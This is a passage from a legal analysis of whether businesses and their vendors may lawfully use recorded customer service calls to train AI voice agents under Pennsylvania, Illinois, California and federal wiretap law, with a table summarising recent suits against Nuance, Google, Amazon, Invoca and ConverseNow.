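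In the version of the exemption that FindLaw lists as current to January 2025, the business must record "for the sole purpose of training, quality control or monitoring by the business". It may then use the recording only for training or quality control, and must destroy it within one year unless another law requires otherwise. Monitoring is a permitted reason to record but not a permitted use of the recording, so a business cannot justify a new use by calling it monitoring.

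The paragraph does not define "training", but it starts with the "personnel" of a business and groups training with quality control and monitoring, which supervisors do. Few legislators can have been thinking of AI in 1998. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1047* also links training to employees in a passage on a related federal exception. It says employers may use equipment for observing staff calls only to find out who needs training or to improve "the quality of service rendered by employees". This prosecutors' manual does not interpret Pennsylvania law, but it shows how lawyers have used the word in this setting.

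The surrounding words make the staff-only reading more likely, but a business could reasonably argue that "training" includes training an AI model. Pennsylvania's legislature did not write "training of employees", and people now commonly speak of training a model. The business could ask a court to apply the word as written, much as Papa John's relied on the exact words "landline telephone".

The Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 5/14-3* is more specific, with an exemption for businesses engaged in market research or "telephone solicitation". It defines solicitation to include taking orders and helping customers use a product, so the exemption covers many ordinary service calls. One person on the call must consent, and the purpose must be quality control, internal research, or "the education or training of employees or contractors" who do this work. The business may not divulge any part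 of the conversation to a third party.

A voice agent is not an employee, and it is hard to classify as a contractor. A vendor could be a contractor, but the exemption covers only calls handled by "live operators" or live interviewers, which suggests that the legislature meant training for people. A business that wants to build its own voice agent would have a stronger argument that the project is internal research. The statute does not define that phrase, and it seems to cover studying one's own service calls to find out which questions a machine could answer, though running the finished agent fits less well.

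Training by a vendor would be very hard to justify in Illinois, because the vendor would normally receive the conversation as a third party. This exemption also refers to live operators, so it doesn't cover a call that a voice agent handles alone. The business would need another legal basis for recording that call and learning from it.

Another Illinois exemption covers consumer hotlines run by makers and sellers of food and drugs. These companies may record incoming calls but must destroy the recordings or hand them to the police within 24 hours. The exemption clearly doesn't allow a company to build up a collection of recordings, though it could in theory train a model on them within that time.

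Federal law limits the purposes for which phone companies may monitor calls. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) bars companies that provide telephone service to the public from using "service observing or random monitoring", except for "mechanical or service quality control checks". "Service observing" is the old industry term for listening to calls to see how well the service works. Training is not among the permitted purposes. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts have almost the same rule.

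This rule does not apply to a shop or bank that merely has a service line. It probably does not stop a phone company from recording calls to its own billing department either, since the company takes part in those calls and can rely on one-party consent. The rule matters most if a phone company samples other people's conversations as it carries them. If the company did that to train a speech recogniser, the listening itself would probably be unlawful without consent from someone on the call. The Wiretap Act also forbids knowingly using unlawfully intercepted calls, so training on them could be a further violation.

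The Wiretap Act's exception for recordings made to commit a crime or a civil wrong also depends on the recorder's purpose. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1055*, that wrong must be something other than the intention to record secretly. A caller relying on this exception would have to show that the planned training was wrongful under some other law, and that the business had this purpose when it recorded her.

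### One Pennsylvania call

Suppose a customer in Pittsburgh phones her insurer on 1 February 2025 to ask why her premium went up. The insurer records the call with the employee's consent, but it plays no notice and the customer doesn't know she is being recorded. The insurer must therefore rely on paragraph 15, which allows it to use the recording only for training or quality control.

That summer, the insurer decides to build its own voice agent. If "training" includes training AI, the insurer may use the recording. If "training" covers only staff, the insurer may use it only if the project can be called quality control. A model that scores employees' calls would fit that description well, but an agent that replaces the employees would fit less well, although the insurer could argue that quicker answers improve the quality of its service.

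Training by a vendor does not qualify under either meaning of "training", because the recording has to serve training "by the business" and only the business may use it. A vendor that builds an agent solely for the insurer could argue that it is acting for the business, but not if it also used the call to improve products for other clients. U.S. Bank customers have sued the software company Pegasystems, partly under Pennsylvania law, and this wording may matter in that case if the bank had consent only from its employees.

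If "training" means staff training, the lawfulness of the recording also depends on when the insurer decided to build the voice agent. If it recorded the call only to coach employees and thought of the agent later, the recording was lawful but the new use is not. If in February it already planned to build the agent, staff training was not its "sole purpose", and the exemption did not cover the recording. Paragraph 15 does not specify whether a forbidden use can make a lawful recording unlawful.

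The insurer must destroy the recording by 1 February 2026. If it trains the agent in the summer of 2025, the deadline is still several months away. If it waits until December 2026, it should have destroyed the file ten months earlier, so the meaning of "training" no longer matters. Another law might require the insurer to keep the call longer, for instance as a business record, but paragraph 15 would still limit what the insurer could do with it.

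It is less certain what must be destroyed besides the audio. The duty applies to "communications recorded" under the exemption. A word-for-word transcript contains nearly everything the customer said, so keeping it would defeat much of the purpose of destroying the audio. A one-line question about premiums that software extracted from the call is harder to classify. Unless another law requires it to keep them, a business that relies on this exemption can never hold more than about a year of original recordings, so it cannot build the kind of many-year archive that several vendors advertise.

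Suppose the insurer had played the usual notice and the customer had stayed on the line. The insurer could then rely on paragraph 4 of section 5704, which allows recording when all parties "have given prior consent to such interception". Paragraph 4 does not list permitted purposes or set a date for destroying the recording, so in December 2026 the insurer could still keep it and train a voice agent on it. The paragraph also would not stop the insurer from passing the file to a vendor.

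Oddly, a caller who hears the notice and stays on the line loses the use limit and the one-year deadline, while a caller who hears nothing keeps both. Pennsylvania's legislature may have thought that a caller who agrees to be recorded needs less protection, which makes sense if the caller understands what the business might do with the recording.

The insurer would also need evidence that the notice played on this particular call. Without that evidence, it would have to rely on paragraph 15 and admit that it should have destroyed the recording. A company that has kept only cleaned-up files without the notice could have trouble proving that the notice played.

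The customer's one remaining argument is that paragraph 4 requires consent to "such interception", and she agreed only to a recording for quality checks. To succeed, she would have to persuade a court that the stated purpose limits her consent. Paragraph 4 does not address this, but federal courts have considered the limits of consent in other settings.

### When consent covers only part of what happened

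The leading early case concerned an employee's private call. Carmie Watkins sold Yellow Pages advertising by phone for L.M. Berry & Company, which told its staff that it monitored sales calls as part of their training and would listen to a personal call only long enough to identify it as personal. In 1980 a friend called Watkins during her lunch break and asked about a job interview. Watkins's supervisor was listening and reported the conversation to her own boss, who fired Watkins the next day. The company soon apologized and took Watkins back, but she left within a week for the new job and sued.

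In *Carmie Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Company* (1983), the company argued that Watkins had agreed to monitoring by taking the job. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, saying that consent "is not necessarily an all or nothing proposition; it can be limited". Watkins had agreed to monitoring of sales calls, and to a few seconds of any personal call. Knowing that the company was able to listen did not amount to consent. The court sent the case back for a jury or trial judge to decide exactly what she had consented to and when the supervisor listening to her call should have hung up.

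Callers can use *Watkins* to argue that a company has to keep to the terms it announced. Berry had described its monitoring as training, and the court did not treat that as unlimited permission. But the limit concerned which conversations the supervisor could hear, and the court said that listening was itself the violation, whatever she heard. It did not decide whether Berry could listen to an ordinary sales call, as agreed, and later use it for another purpose.

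Twenty years later, *In re Pharmatrak* (2003) applied the idea to a vendor. Drug companies had bought a service called NETcompare from Pharmatrak to compare traffic on their websites. They insisted that it must not collect personal information, and Pharmatrak assured them that it could not, but the service collected some anyway. A lower court held that the drug companies had consented simply by buying the service. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed, saying that judges must ask about the "dimensions of the consent" and whether the interception went beyond them.

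The court also put the burden of proving consent on the party relying on it, because that party is more likely to have the evidence. This helps callers in federal wiretap cases, since the business or vendor would have to show what the notice covered. Visitors to the websites had not consented either, because nothing on the sites told them that an outside company was collecting their information. The court added that poor notice will almost always defeat a claim of implied consent.

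*Pharmatrak* also matters when a business limits what its vendor may do. Under one-party consent, a vendor may try to rely on the business's permission instead of the caller's. If the business agreed to transcription but prohibited the vendor from collecting calls for the vendor's own models, buying the software would not count as consent to that collection. But the court distinguished earlier cases in which clients had bought a service because it built profiles of users. A business that knowingly signs a contract allowing its vendor to train on calls is more like those clients.

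Like *Watkins*, the case was about how information was originally obtained. Pharmatrak's software copied data while people were using the websites. The court mentioned a debate over whether taking material from storage counts as interception, but did not resolve it. Several other courts had said it does not. On their view, a business that opens a two-year-old recording to train a model is not intercepting the call again, so the caller would have to challenge the original recording.

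The Ninth Circuit's *Calhoun v. Google, LLC* (2024) is probably the most useful decision for callers, because that court covers California. Users of Google's Chrome browser had chosen not to sync it with their Google accounts, but Google said they had still consented to its data collection under its general privacy policy. The appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to consider what a reasonable user would have understood, according to *Ninth Circuit Revives Case Challenging Google's Bait-and-Switch Data Practices* (2024) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the users.

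Womble Bond Dickinson's *Calhoun v. Google* points out that the claims in that case included some under CIPA, so the reasoning could apply to recorded calls. In a later case about the Flo health app, the Northern District of California quoted *Calhoun*'s rule that a person must have consented "to the particular conduct, or to substantially the same conduct". A company also loses the consent defence if it goes beyond what the person agreed to.

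Under that test, a dispute over a quality notice would depend on how similar the two uses are. Scoring a call with a program is much like having a supervisor review it, so a court could fairly easily treat the two as "substantially the same conduct". Training an in-house voice agent is less similar, because the business extracts what customers ask and how employees answer so that a machine can do the work. When a vendor trains a product for other companies, both the activity and the beneficiary are different, so a judge who follows *Calhoun* closely would have good reason to doubt that "for quality" covers that use.

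A company could reply that the relevant "conduct" is the recording, and that the caller agreed to be recorded. This is a strong reply under sections 632 and 632.7, which prohibit recording without consent but do not restrict later use. The caller's best answer is to show that the company already intended to train AI when it recorded her. She could then argue that she agreed to a recording for one purpose and the company made it for another. If the company did not decide to train AI on the recording until years later, her original consent is much harder to challenge. She might need a different kind of claim, based on a broken promise or a broader right to privacy.

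Evidence of early intent to train on calls may be easier to find for vendors than for businesses. A vendor can hardly claim that it decided to train on calls only after recording them if its contract already reserved the right to do so. A restaurant that recorded calls in 2019 to settle disputes about orders, and bought a voice agent in 2026, can probably say that it had no such plan when it made the recordings.

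Limited consent may also give businesses a reason to say less. A caller can at least rely on the words "for quality purposes", while "this call will be recorded" states no limit for the company to exceed. *Calhoun*'s reasonable-person test reduces this advantage, because people may expect limits that nobody has stated.

### What courts have decided about quality notices

No court appears to have decided whether callers who hear a notice that mentions only "quality" or "training" have consented to AI analysis of the call or to its use in training a voice agent. The closest cases ended or moved forward on other grounds.

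The caller in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* alleged that she heard no notice, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025), so the case did not test a notice's wording. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that the judge let her claims under sections 631 and 632 go ahead in August 2025. The decision helps callers who heard no notice, but it gives businesses little guidance on what their existing notices allow.

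The claims against Google over its call-centre software also survived an early motion to dismiss. Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes (2026) note in *AI Transcription Tools* that those callers said nobody had told them about the transcription and analysis. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling does not establish what the callers knew or agreed to. In a similar case against Otter, whose software transcribes online meetings, no court had ruled on the merits by the end of April 2026. The judge in *Guerra* decided the case on the type of telephone, so he or she did not need to consider what any notice meant.

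Businesses have a more favorable precedent on the recording itself. Charfoos and colleagues cite *Rojas v. HSBC Card Services* (2023), in which a California appeals court rejected CIPA claims because the plaintiff had impliedly consented to call recording. The case supports the ordinary use of recording notices, but Charfoos and colleagues cite it on consent to be recorded, not consent to AI training. They advise companies to disclose clearly any use of data for training or reuse in AI models, and to get consent where possible.

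A court that does reach the issue may not be able to decide it from the notice alone. *Watkins* left the extent of consent to a jury or trial judge, and the Northern District of California has said that consent usually depends on the facts. The parties would probably have to show what the caller heard, what the business planned at the time and how a reasonable person would have understood the message. A ruling for one caller might therefore not protect another who heard a different message, or who called before the business had thought of using AI.

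## Whether a vendor that trains on calls is a separate listener

Callers who sue a vendor usually rely on section 631 of CIPA, which covers outsiders who listen in on a call. If the vendor's software is only the business's tool, no outsider was listening and the claim fails, even if the recording notice never mentioned the vendor. If the vendor is a separate listener, it needs the caller's consent to hear the call at all. Federal judges disagree about how to decide whether a vendor is a tool or a separate listener. The callers' best evidence is often the vendor's announcement that it may use calls to improve its products.

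### What section 631 forbids

Section 631 has four clauses, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in its *Taylor v. ConverseNow* order. The tapping clause forbids intentionally tapping a telephone line or making an unauthorized connection to it. The listening clause covers anyone who willfully reads a message, or tries to learn its meaning, while it is in transit and without the consent of everyone involved. The use clause forbids using, for any purpose, information obtained in either of those ways. The helping clause applies to anyone who aids, hires or conspires with another person to do any of these things.

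A vendor and its client can break several of these clauses on one call. Suppose a bank's vendor transcribes a conversation as it happens, without the caller's consent, and adds the transcript to a training set three months later. If the vendor is an outsider, the transcription violates the listening clause and the training violates the use clause. The bank could be liable under the helping clause because it hired the vendor.

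The three-month delay doesn't protect the vendor, because the vendor was already listening during the call. Section 631 fits software that runs during a call much better than it fits the sale of a bank's old recordings to a developer, because *Taylor* used the federal definition of interception, which covers only acquiring a call during transmission.

The bank does not violate the listening clause by hearing its own customer. In June 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that a party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, according to the National Law Review. The court ruled for Papa John's in a suit over software that recorded what visitors did on the company's website. The bank still needs consent under section 632 to record a confidential call.

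### The tape recorder and the second listener

California courts start from the two older cases that Google and the callers rely on. *Rogers v. Ulrich* cleared a man who taped his own call, and *Ribas v. Clark* treated someone who listened in at an ex-wife's request as an outsider. A vendor's software resembles the recorder in *Rogers* because the business chose it and uses it on its own calls. It also resembles the listener in *Ribas* because it belongs to another company, which may learn what the caller says without the caller knowing.

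Judges developed the two modern tests in cases about websites. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the weight-loss company Noom used software from FullStory to replay visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling. FullStory captured the data, stored it on its own servers and let Noom analyse it. Because the visitors didn't allege that FullStory used the data for itself, the judge treated FullStory as an extension of Noom and compared its software to a tape recorder. Under this extension test, a vendor is a separate listener only if it uses the communications for its own purposes.

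*Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) involved similar software, but the judge followed *Ribas* and held that a vendor is an outsider if it is capable of using the recordings for another purpose, whether or not it does so. A growing number of federal trial judges have adopted this capability test.

*Javier* gives two reasons why a vendor can count as an outsider without using the call. First, section 631 already has a separate clause on use. If a vendor counted as an outsider only when it used a call, callers would have to prove use under the listening clause too, and the legislature didn't write it that way. Second, the court in *Ribas* was concerned that someone unannounced was listening, and never asked what that listener meant to do with the information.

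The listening and use clauses still cover different conduct under the extension test, because the test considers use only when a party to the call brought the listener in. A stranger who taps a phone line breaks the listening clause under either test, even if he never uses what he hears. The argument from *Ribas* is harder for vendors to answer, because a party to the call had brought in the listener in that case too.

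The best argument for the extension test is practical. Few businesses now build their own recording equipment, and a company that stores recordings for others can often open them. A business that records calls on its own equipment can rely on *Rogers*. If it uses an online recording service instead, a broad capability test could make the vendor a wiretapper even if nobody there ever listens. The extension test also gives vendors a reason not to use their clients' calls for their own purposes.

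A caller could answer that she can't tell before she sues whether the vendor trains on her call, because she can read its terms of service but can't inspect its training data. Under the capability test, her case can reach discovery, when the vendor has to hand over evidence.

Some judges avoid the problem by asking only whether the vendor is a separate legal entity. The *Taylor* court found this approach less helpful. It would make nearly every outside supplier a third party, including one that only stores files.

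If a vendor uses calls to train products that it sells to others, the two tests usually give the same answer. *Graham* protected FullStory because nobody alleged that it used the data itself. The choice of test matters more when a vendor denies training or when the caller has evidence only of the vendor's contractual rights. It also matters when a vendor builds a voice agent solely for the bank whose calls it processes. That vendor would have a good argument under the extension test, but under the capability test it could still count as a separate listener if it were able to use the calls for other purposes.

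### What makes a vendor capable

Judges have generally looked for something more specific than the ability to copy a recording into a training set, which nearly any company holding one has. A caller's allegations can matter a lot, as in *Yockey v. Salesforce*, where customers who had used an online chat sued Salesforce, which supplied the software. In 2023 the judge adopted the capability test but found that the complaint didn't show Salesforce could use the chats for anything except passing them to its client. The customers then added details about how Salesforce trained its AI models on such communications, and in 2024 the judge accepted that Salesforce was a third party.

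In other website cases, judges rejected vague claims that a vendor harvested chats, and claims that alleged only that a vendor stored them. A caller would have a much easier time making a claim against a voice-agent vendor whose website advertises that it learns from every call.

It is less clear whether a vendor can avoid being treated as a separate listener by promising not to use the calls. That promise removes its right to train on them but not its technical ability to do so. Google's experience, described below, suggests that a contract term allowing training with the client's permission gives a vendor little protection. A flat prohibition on training would be better evidence for the vendor, and a system that prevents it from opening the recordings would be better still. A voice agent can't work that way during a live call, because it has to process the caller's words to reply.

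### The call cases

The first of the recent rulings on service calls came in May 2024, in *Turner v. Nuance Communications, Inc.*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Customers of Chase bank had sued Nuance, whose Gatekeeper software identifies callers by making a voiceprint, a numerical description of someone's voice, and comparing it with the voices of later callers. The customers said nobody had told them Nuance was involved.

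Nuance responded by citing Chase's account agreement, in which the bank reserved the right to record and monitor its phone calls with customers. Some versions were unusually explicit, adding that Chase might use a customer's voice to verify their identity. The customers had accepted the agreement in writing, but they argued that it was too ambiguous to cover Nuance. TCPAWorld's *Javier Lives* (2024) reports that the court ruled Nuance had not shown enough evidence of consent to end the case. The court also followed *Javier* in treating Nuance as a third party, because Nuance might use the voiceprints to improve its own product.

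A month later, Google won the first ruling in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024), brought by the Verizon customer Misael Ambriz in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin relied on Section 631's exemption for telephone companies and their agents when they act to operate the company's services, so the ruling did not depend on either test. She found that Verizon was a telephone company and that Google was acting as its agent. Ambriz argued that the exemption covers only wiretapping necessary to provide the service, but the judge found no such limit in the text.

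She reasoned in part that callers would reasonably believe Verizon provided the virtual agent, which made Google look like Verizon's representative. A bank or restaurant has no comparable exemption for its vendor to rely on. Even for a phone company's vendor, the exemption would be harder to apply to training that improves products for other clients. The order describes Google helping Verizon with its customers and doesn't discuss any use of the calls for Google's own products.

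In July 2024 a federal court in Seattle applied California's law to Amazon. Andrea Gladstone had called Capital One, which uses Amazon Connect to record and analyse calls. According to People For the American Way, she said that no one had told her about Amazon's role. Amazon's service terms allowed it to use call content to develop and improve its machine-learning and AI technologies.

In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington let Gladstone's case proceed. The judge noted that there was "no evidence" that Amazon Connect was incapable of using the data for another purpose. This version of the capability test is demanding for vendors because it seems to expect them to show that they cannot use the data in other ways. In *Yockey*, by contrast, the customers at first lost because they had not described what Salesforce could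 do.

In another case, a woman phoned VITAS, a healthcare provider, about hospice care for her grandmother. She didn't know that software from Invoca was listening and producing data about the call's purpose and result. Invoca's terms reserved the right to use such data for its own business and product development, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Tate v. VITAS Healthcare Corporation*. The woman sued VITAS for enabling Invoca to listen. In January 2025, Judge Daniel Calabretta let the suit go ahead, ruling that Invoca's ability to use the recordings for its own purposes could be enough to make it a separate listener, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vitas Healthcare Lawsuit Advances Over Call-Center Recordings* (2025).

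Google lost the second round the following month, when a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed. The suit now included callers to other businesses, including a large home-improvement chain. The court adopted the capability test although Google said it had not trained on the callers' data. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) reports that the court considered terms letting Google use the data once a client agreed enough to suggest that Google had the necessary ability.

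The tests could treat Google very differently. If Google's account is accurate, the extension test would probably protect it. Under the capability test, permission from Home Depot or Verizon could make Google an outside listener before it had trained on any calls, and the caller would have no say in whether the client gave that permission.

Google also argued that section 631 covers only wired telephone lines. The court answered that smartphones are telephone instruments, as Goodwin explains. The later *Guerra* ruling on internet calls doesn't decide this point, because it concerned section 632.7.

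### A quality notice in front of a judge

The ruling most directly relevant to recording notices came in March 2025, in a suit by customers of the television companies DISH and DirecTV. The customers admitted hearing a notice. DISH told callers that it would monitor and record calls "for quality assurance or training purposes", while DirecTV mentioned only quality assurance. The vendor was again Invoca, which claimed the right to use data from the calls to "market" and "enhance" its own services.

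In *Busby v. Invoca, Inc* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that these notices "did not request or obtain plaintiffs' consent for Invoca to record the calls". He also found it plausible that the callers expected their conversations to stay between themselves and the television companies. He did not name either test, but he relied on both Invoca being a separate company and its claim to use the data.

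*Busby* is an early ruling against the broad reading of a recording notice. It is more useful to callers than most such rulings because the judge had the undisputed wording of the notices in front of him. But he addressed the point in a single sentence and did not explain how he interpreted "training". He objected that an unnamed company recorded the calls. A television company that made its own recordings and used them to train its own voice agent could therefore argue that *Busby* has little relevance to its case.

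One of the callers lived in Pennsylvania, and the judge also allowed a claim under that state's wiretap law for the same reasons. A Pennsylvania business that relies on its quality notice to show that all parties consented can't safely assume the notice covers a vendor too.

### When the vendor answers the phone

*Taylor v. ConverseNow* is the closest of these cases to the main use of voice agents. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She gave it her order, name, address and credit-card number. ConverseNow worked in more than a thousand restaurants in 43 states. The company said on its website that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations each month, for the benefit of "new and existing partners alike".

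ConverseNow called itself an extension of Domino's, but it also argued that it was a party to the call because its software was talking to Taylor. Most vendors in the earlier cases could not make that argument. It has some merit, because Taylor knew that the voice on the line could hear her, which is the situation in *Rogers*. Massachusetts's highest court reasoned similarly in the Barstool Sports case.

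In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston rejected the argument, because Taylor had called Domino's and thought she was still talking to Domino's. A similar belief had helped Google in Ambriz's first case, but here it helped the caller. The two rulings are compatible, because a telephone company's agents have an exemption that a pizza chain's vendor lacks. Still, the result is odd for a voice agent that introduces itself honestly. If the software had identified itself as ConverseNow's at the start, Taylor would have found it much harder to argue that an unknown company was listening.

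Illston adopted the capability test and found that ConverseNow met it. Under her order, a caller must prove that the vendor meant to intercept the call, but can show that the vendor is an outsider without proving that it meant to use the caller's words for its own ends. ConverseNow had tailored its product to Domino's phone system, which was enough at that stage to suggest that it had recorded calls intentionally.

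ConverseNow agreed to settle, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (June 2026), so the case will probably not produce a final answer.

Invoca lost another motion in November 2025, in a case over calls to AT&T. The case, *Valencia v. Invoca*, is in the Central District of California (Law360, *Martin Valencia et al v. Invoca, Inc*, 2025), though Farley and Saladrigas mistakenly place it in the Southern District in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (2026). They report that Judge Hernán Vera adopted the capability test and found that the callers had also alleged actual use. On those allegations, Invoca was using the calls for its own purposes and was not merely AT&T's agent (Bloomberg Law, *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls*, 2025), so the callers would have had a good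 case under the extension test too.

| Case | What callers heard or were told | Evidence of training or other own use | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Turner v. Nuance*, May 2024 | Chase's written terms on recording; nothing about Nuance, callers say | Voiceprint database that Nuance might use to improve its product | Capability | Allowed in part |
| *Ambriz v. Google*, June 2024 | Notice not at issue | Not considered | Neither: telephone-company exemption | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
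| *Gladstone v. Amazon*, July 2024 | Nothing about Amazon, caller says | Terms allow use of calls to improve AI | Capability | Allowed |
| *Tate v. VITAS*, January 2025 | Caller unaware of the software | Terms reserve data for product development | Capability | Allowed |
| *Ambriz v. Google*, February 2025 | Callers say they did not consent to transcription or analysis | Terms allow use with client's permission; Google denies training | Capability | Allowed |
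| *Busby v. Invoca*, March 2025 | "Quality assurance or training"; "quality assurance" | Vendor claims right to "enhance" its services | Neither named: separate company with its own uses | Allowed |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, August 2025 | No notice, caller says | Website and privacy policy describe learning from calls | Capability | Allowed; later settled |
| *Valencia v. Invoca*, November 2025 | Callers say they did not consent | Alleged ability and actual use | Capability | Allowed |

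The evidence of training comes mostly from documents the vendors wrote for other audiences. On a website, for example, a vendor advertises to restaurants that its product keeps improving, and terms of service allow the vendor to develop new products. The customer suing SoundHound over her Chipotle call also relies on such documents. Bleicher and Landis note that she filed in a California court and made only state-law claims, probably because federal courts can be stricter about proof of harm, which is why *Lien v. Talkdesk* failed.

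### How much these rulings decide

Every outcome in the table is a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge took the caller's allegations as true and decided only whether they plausibly amounted to a violation. "Allowed" doesn't mean the vendor trained on her call, or even that it was able to.

The same procedure limited how much Chase's account agreement helped Nuance. Appeals judges have warned that a defendant could defeat a good claim by introducing its own documents before the other side has gathered evidence. A judge or jury might later find that the customers read the agreement and understood it to cover outside software. The scope of most recording notices is still undecided for similar reasons, and even in *Busby*, Invoca can still produce evidence about what callers knew.

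In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a customer said that the shoe company's vendor could read her online chat messages. The Ninth Circuit reviewed her claim after both sides had gathered evidence. According to Fisher Phillips, the court upheld judgment for Converse partly because there was no proof that the vendor had read the messages or tried to.

The capability test still stands because it decides only whether the vendor is an outsider. The listening clause also requires the outsider to read the message or try to learn what it means. That requirement could defeat a claim against a company that only stores encrypted recordings. It helps the maker of a voice agent much less, since the software has to work out what the caller wants before it can answer.

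All the call rulings come from federal trial judges, and one trial judge's decision doesn't bind another. Judges have applied the capability test in most of the recent call cases, but a vendor can still ask the next judge to follow *Graham*.

### What 10,000 calls could cost

CIPA lets a caller recover at least $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss (Privacy World, 2025). If each call counted as one violation, a vendor that unlawfully listened to 10,000 calls would face at least $50 million in damages. ConverseNow advertised millions of conversations a month across the country, so 10,000 calls would be less than 1% of its monthly total.

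The total depends on how a court counts. Judy Galanter wants damages from Cresta under two provisions, and awarding both would bring the total to $100 million. If a court counted people instead of calls, and 4,000 people had made the 10,000 calls, the total under one provision would be $20 million. These amounts are before any settlement, and the callers would first have to persuade the court to let them sue as a group.

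Consent could reduce the bill more than any of this. If the vendor could prove that 7,000 of the calls opened with a notice that covered its involvement, the bill for the remaining 3,000 would be $15 million. To prove this, it would need to know which message played on each call.

None of these figures depends on how much the training was worth. A company that used 10,000 calls to improve its speech recogniser slightly would face the same damages as one that built its whole product on them. A vendor is safest giving up the right to train on calls it doesn't need.

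### California's rule for service providers

California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), is less strict with vendors. It treats a vendor as a "service provider" when the vendor handles personal information for a business under a contract with certain limits. Section 7050 of the CCPA regulations, in the version that took effect in 2023, lets a service provider use the information internally to build or improve the services it provides to the business, even if the contract doesn't mention this purpose. But the provider may not use the information to perform services for anyone else.

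In the regulation's example, a company that sends marketing emails for its clients may study how one client's customers respond and use what it learns to improve its service for everyone. But it may not use that client's mailing list to send emails for another client.

Some vendor training could fit this rule. Using a bank's calls to make software better at recognising account numbers, then selling that software to other banks, looks much like the email company's improvement. Giving another client the recordings would be more like sharing the mailing list. Using calls from one bank's customers to train a voice agent to answer another's falls somewhere between the two, especially if the model keeps details of particular calls.

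The CCPA regulation allows such a vendor to use the bank's calls to improve its service, but under the capability test, that permission helps a caller show that the vendor is a separate listener. Complying with the CCPA doesn't solve this problem, because the regulation governs what a vendor does with information from the business, while section 631 requires the caller's consent to the listening.

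Vendors could cite the regulation in their defence, arguing that California already regards improving a service as part of providing it, so a vendor that does only this isn't acting for its own ends. The argument would be fairly good under the extension test but weaker under the capability test, because the vendor might be able to do more than the regulation allows. Neither the *Taylor* nor the *Busby* order deals with this argument.

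The two laws also give callers different remedies. A legislative report warned that the CCPA doesn't let individuals sue over routine tracking (CalMatters, 2026). A caller who objects to training is therefore likely to sue under CIPA, which provides $5,000 per violation, even if the CCPA describes the vendor's conduct more closely.

### The attempt to narrow CIPA

Businesses asked California's legislature to end many of these suits. Senate Bill 690, introduced in March 2025, would have barred private lawsuits under sections 631, 632 and 632.7 over anything done for a "commercial business purpose", according to Fenwick. A vendor could have argued strongly that improving its product was such a purpose. The Senate passed the bill 35 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), but the broad version stalled in the Assembly.

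Supporters of the change got some help in October 2025, when Judge Vince Chhabria called CIPA "a total mess" when applied to modern web technology and urged lawmakers to start again. His complaint is less convincing for service calls. The legislature wrote the law in 1967 to stop people from secretly listening to telephone conversations, and a vendor's software that transcribes a call to a bank is much closer to that than a website's tracking code is.

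The version that passed in August 2026, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, is far narrower. It ends only private suits that accuse websites and apps of breaking CIPA's rule on pen registers, devices that record the numbers or addresses someone contacts but not what the person says. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) notes that callers can still sue over confidential conversations recorded without everyone's consent.

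The new law may even increase the legal risk for vendors that train on calls. Pan, Kiefer and Landis expect lawyers who can no longer bring pen-register claims to turn to section 631 (*Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, 2026). Section 631 claims are harder to plead, because the information must be the content of a communication and the vendor must intercept it in transit. Both are fairly easy to allege when a voice agent answers the call.

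Newsom also asked the legislature to look at other old parts of CIPA that he considers open to abuse. Pan and colleagues take this to mean the wiretapping section, which lawmakers discussed changing in 2025 before the effort stalled.

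## Whether training is part of providing the phone service

Some vendors have a defence under the federal Wiretap Act that makes consent unnecessary. The Act exempts companies that provide communication services, such as phone companies, when they listen to calls in the ordinary course of business. In 2026 a federal judge in Illinois applied this exception to RingCentral, which sells business phone service with built-in AI. She held that training the AI on callers' conversations was connected closely enough to providing the service to qualify. If she is right, a phone provider can train on calls without breaking the Act, whatever the wording of the recording notice.

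### The exception for communications providers

LexBlog explains that the exception comes from two definitions. Intercepting a call means acquiring its contents with a "device", and Congress defined "device" to exclude any equipment that a communications provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business". For example, a phone company that stores a voicemail acquires the words of the message but does not intercept them.

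Courts read "ordinary course" in two ways, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC et al* (2026). Under the narrow reading, the provider's need to intercept calls must have some connection with its ability to supply its service. The broad reading covers anything a provider does for its "legitimate business purposes". A phone company that scanned calls to sell advertising could probably satisfy the broad reading but would have trouble with the narrow one, because it could connect the calls without scanning them.

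A bank or restaurant that merely has a service line does not provide a communication service, and some AI vendors may not either. Cresta's software assists employees during calls, so Cresta would first have to show that this counts as a communication service. It never had to argue the point against Judy Galanter, who sued under California law. That case settled before the court ruled, according to lawsnap, in *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?*

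### Megan Lisota's calls

Megan Lisota phoned a clinic run by her dental provider, Tru Family Dental, several times over two years, giving her name and asking about appointments. Tru had outsourced its administration and some of its calls to Heartland Dental, a company that supports more than 1,700 practices, according to Busch in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. Heartland had moved its clinics onto a single phone system run by RingCentral.

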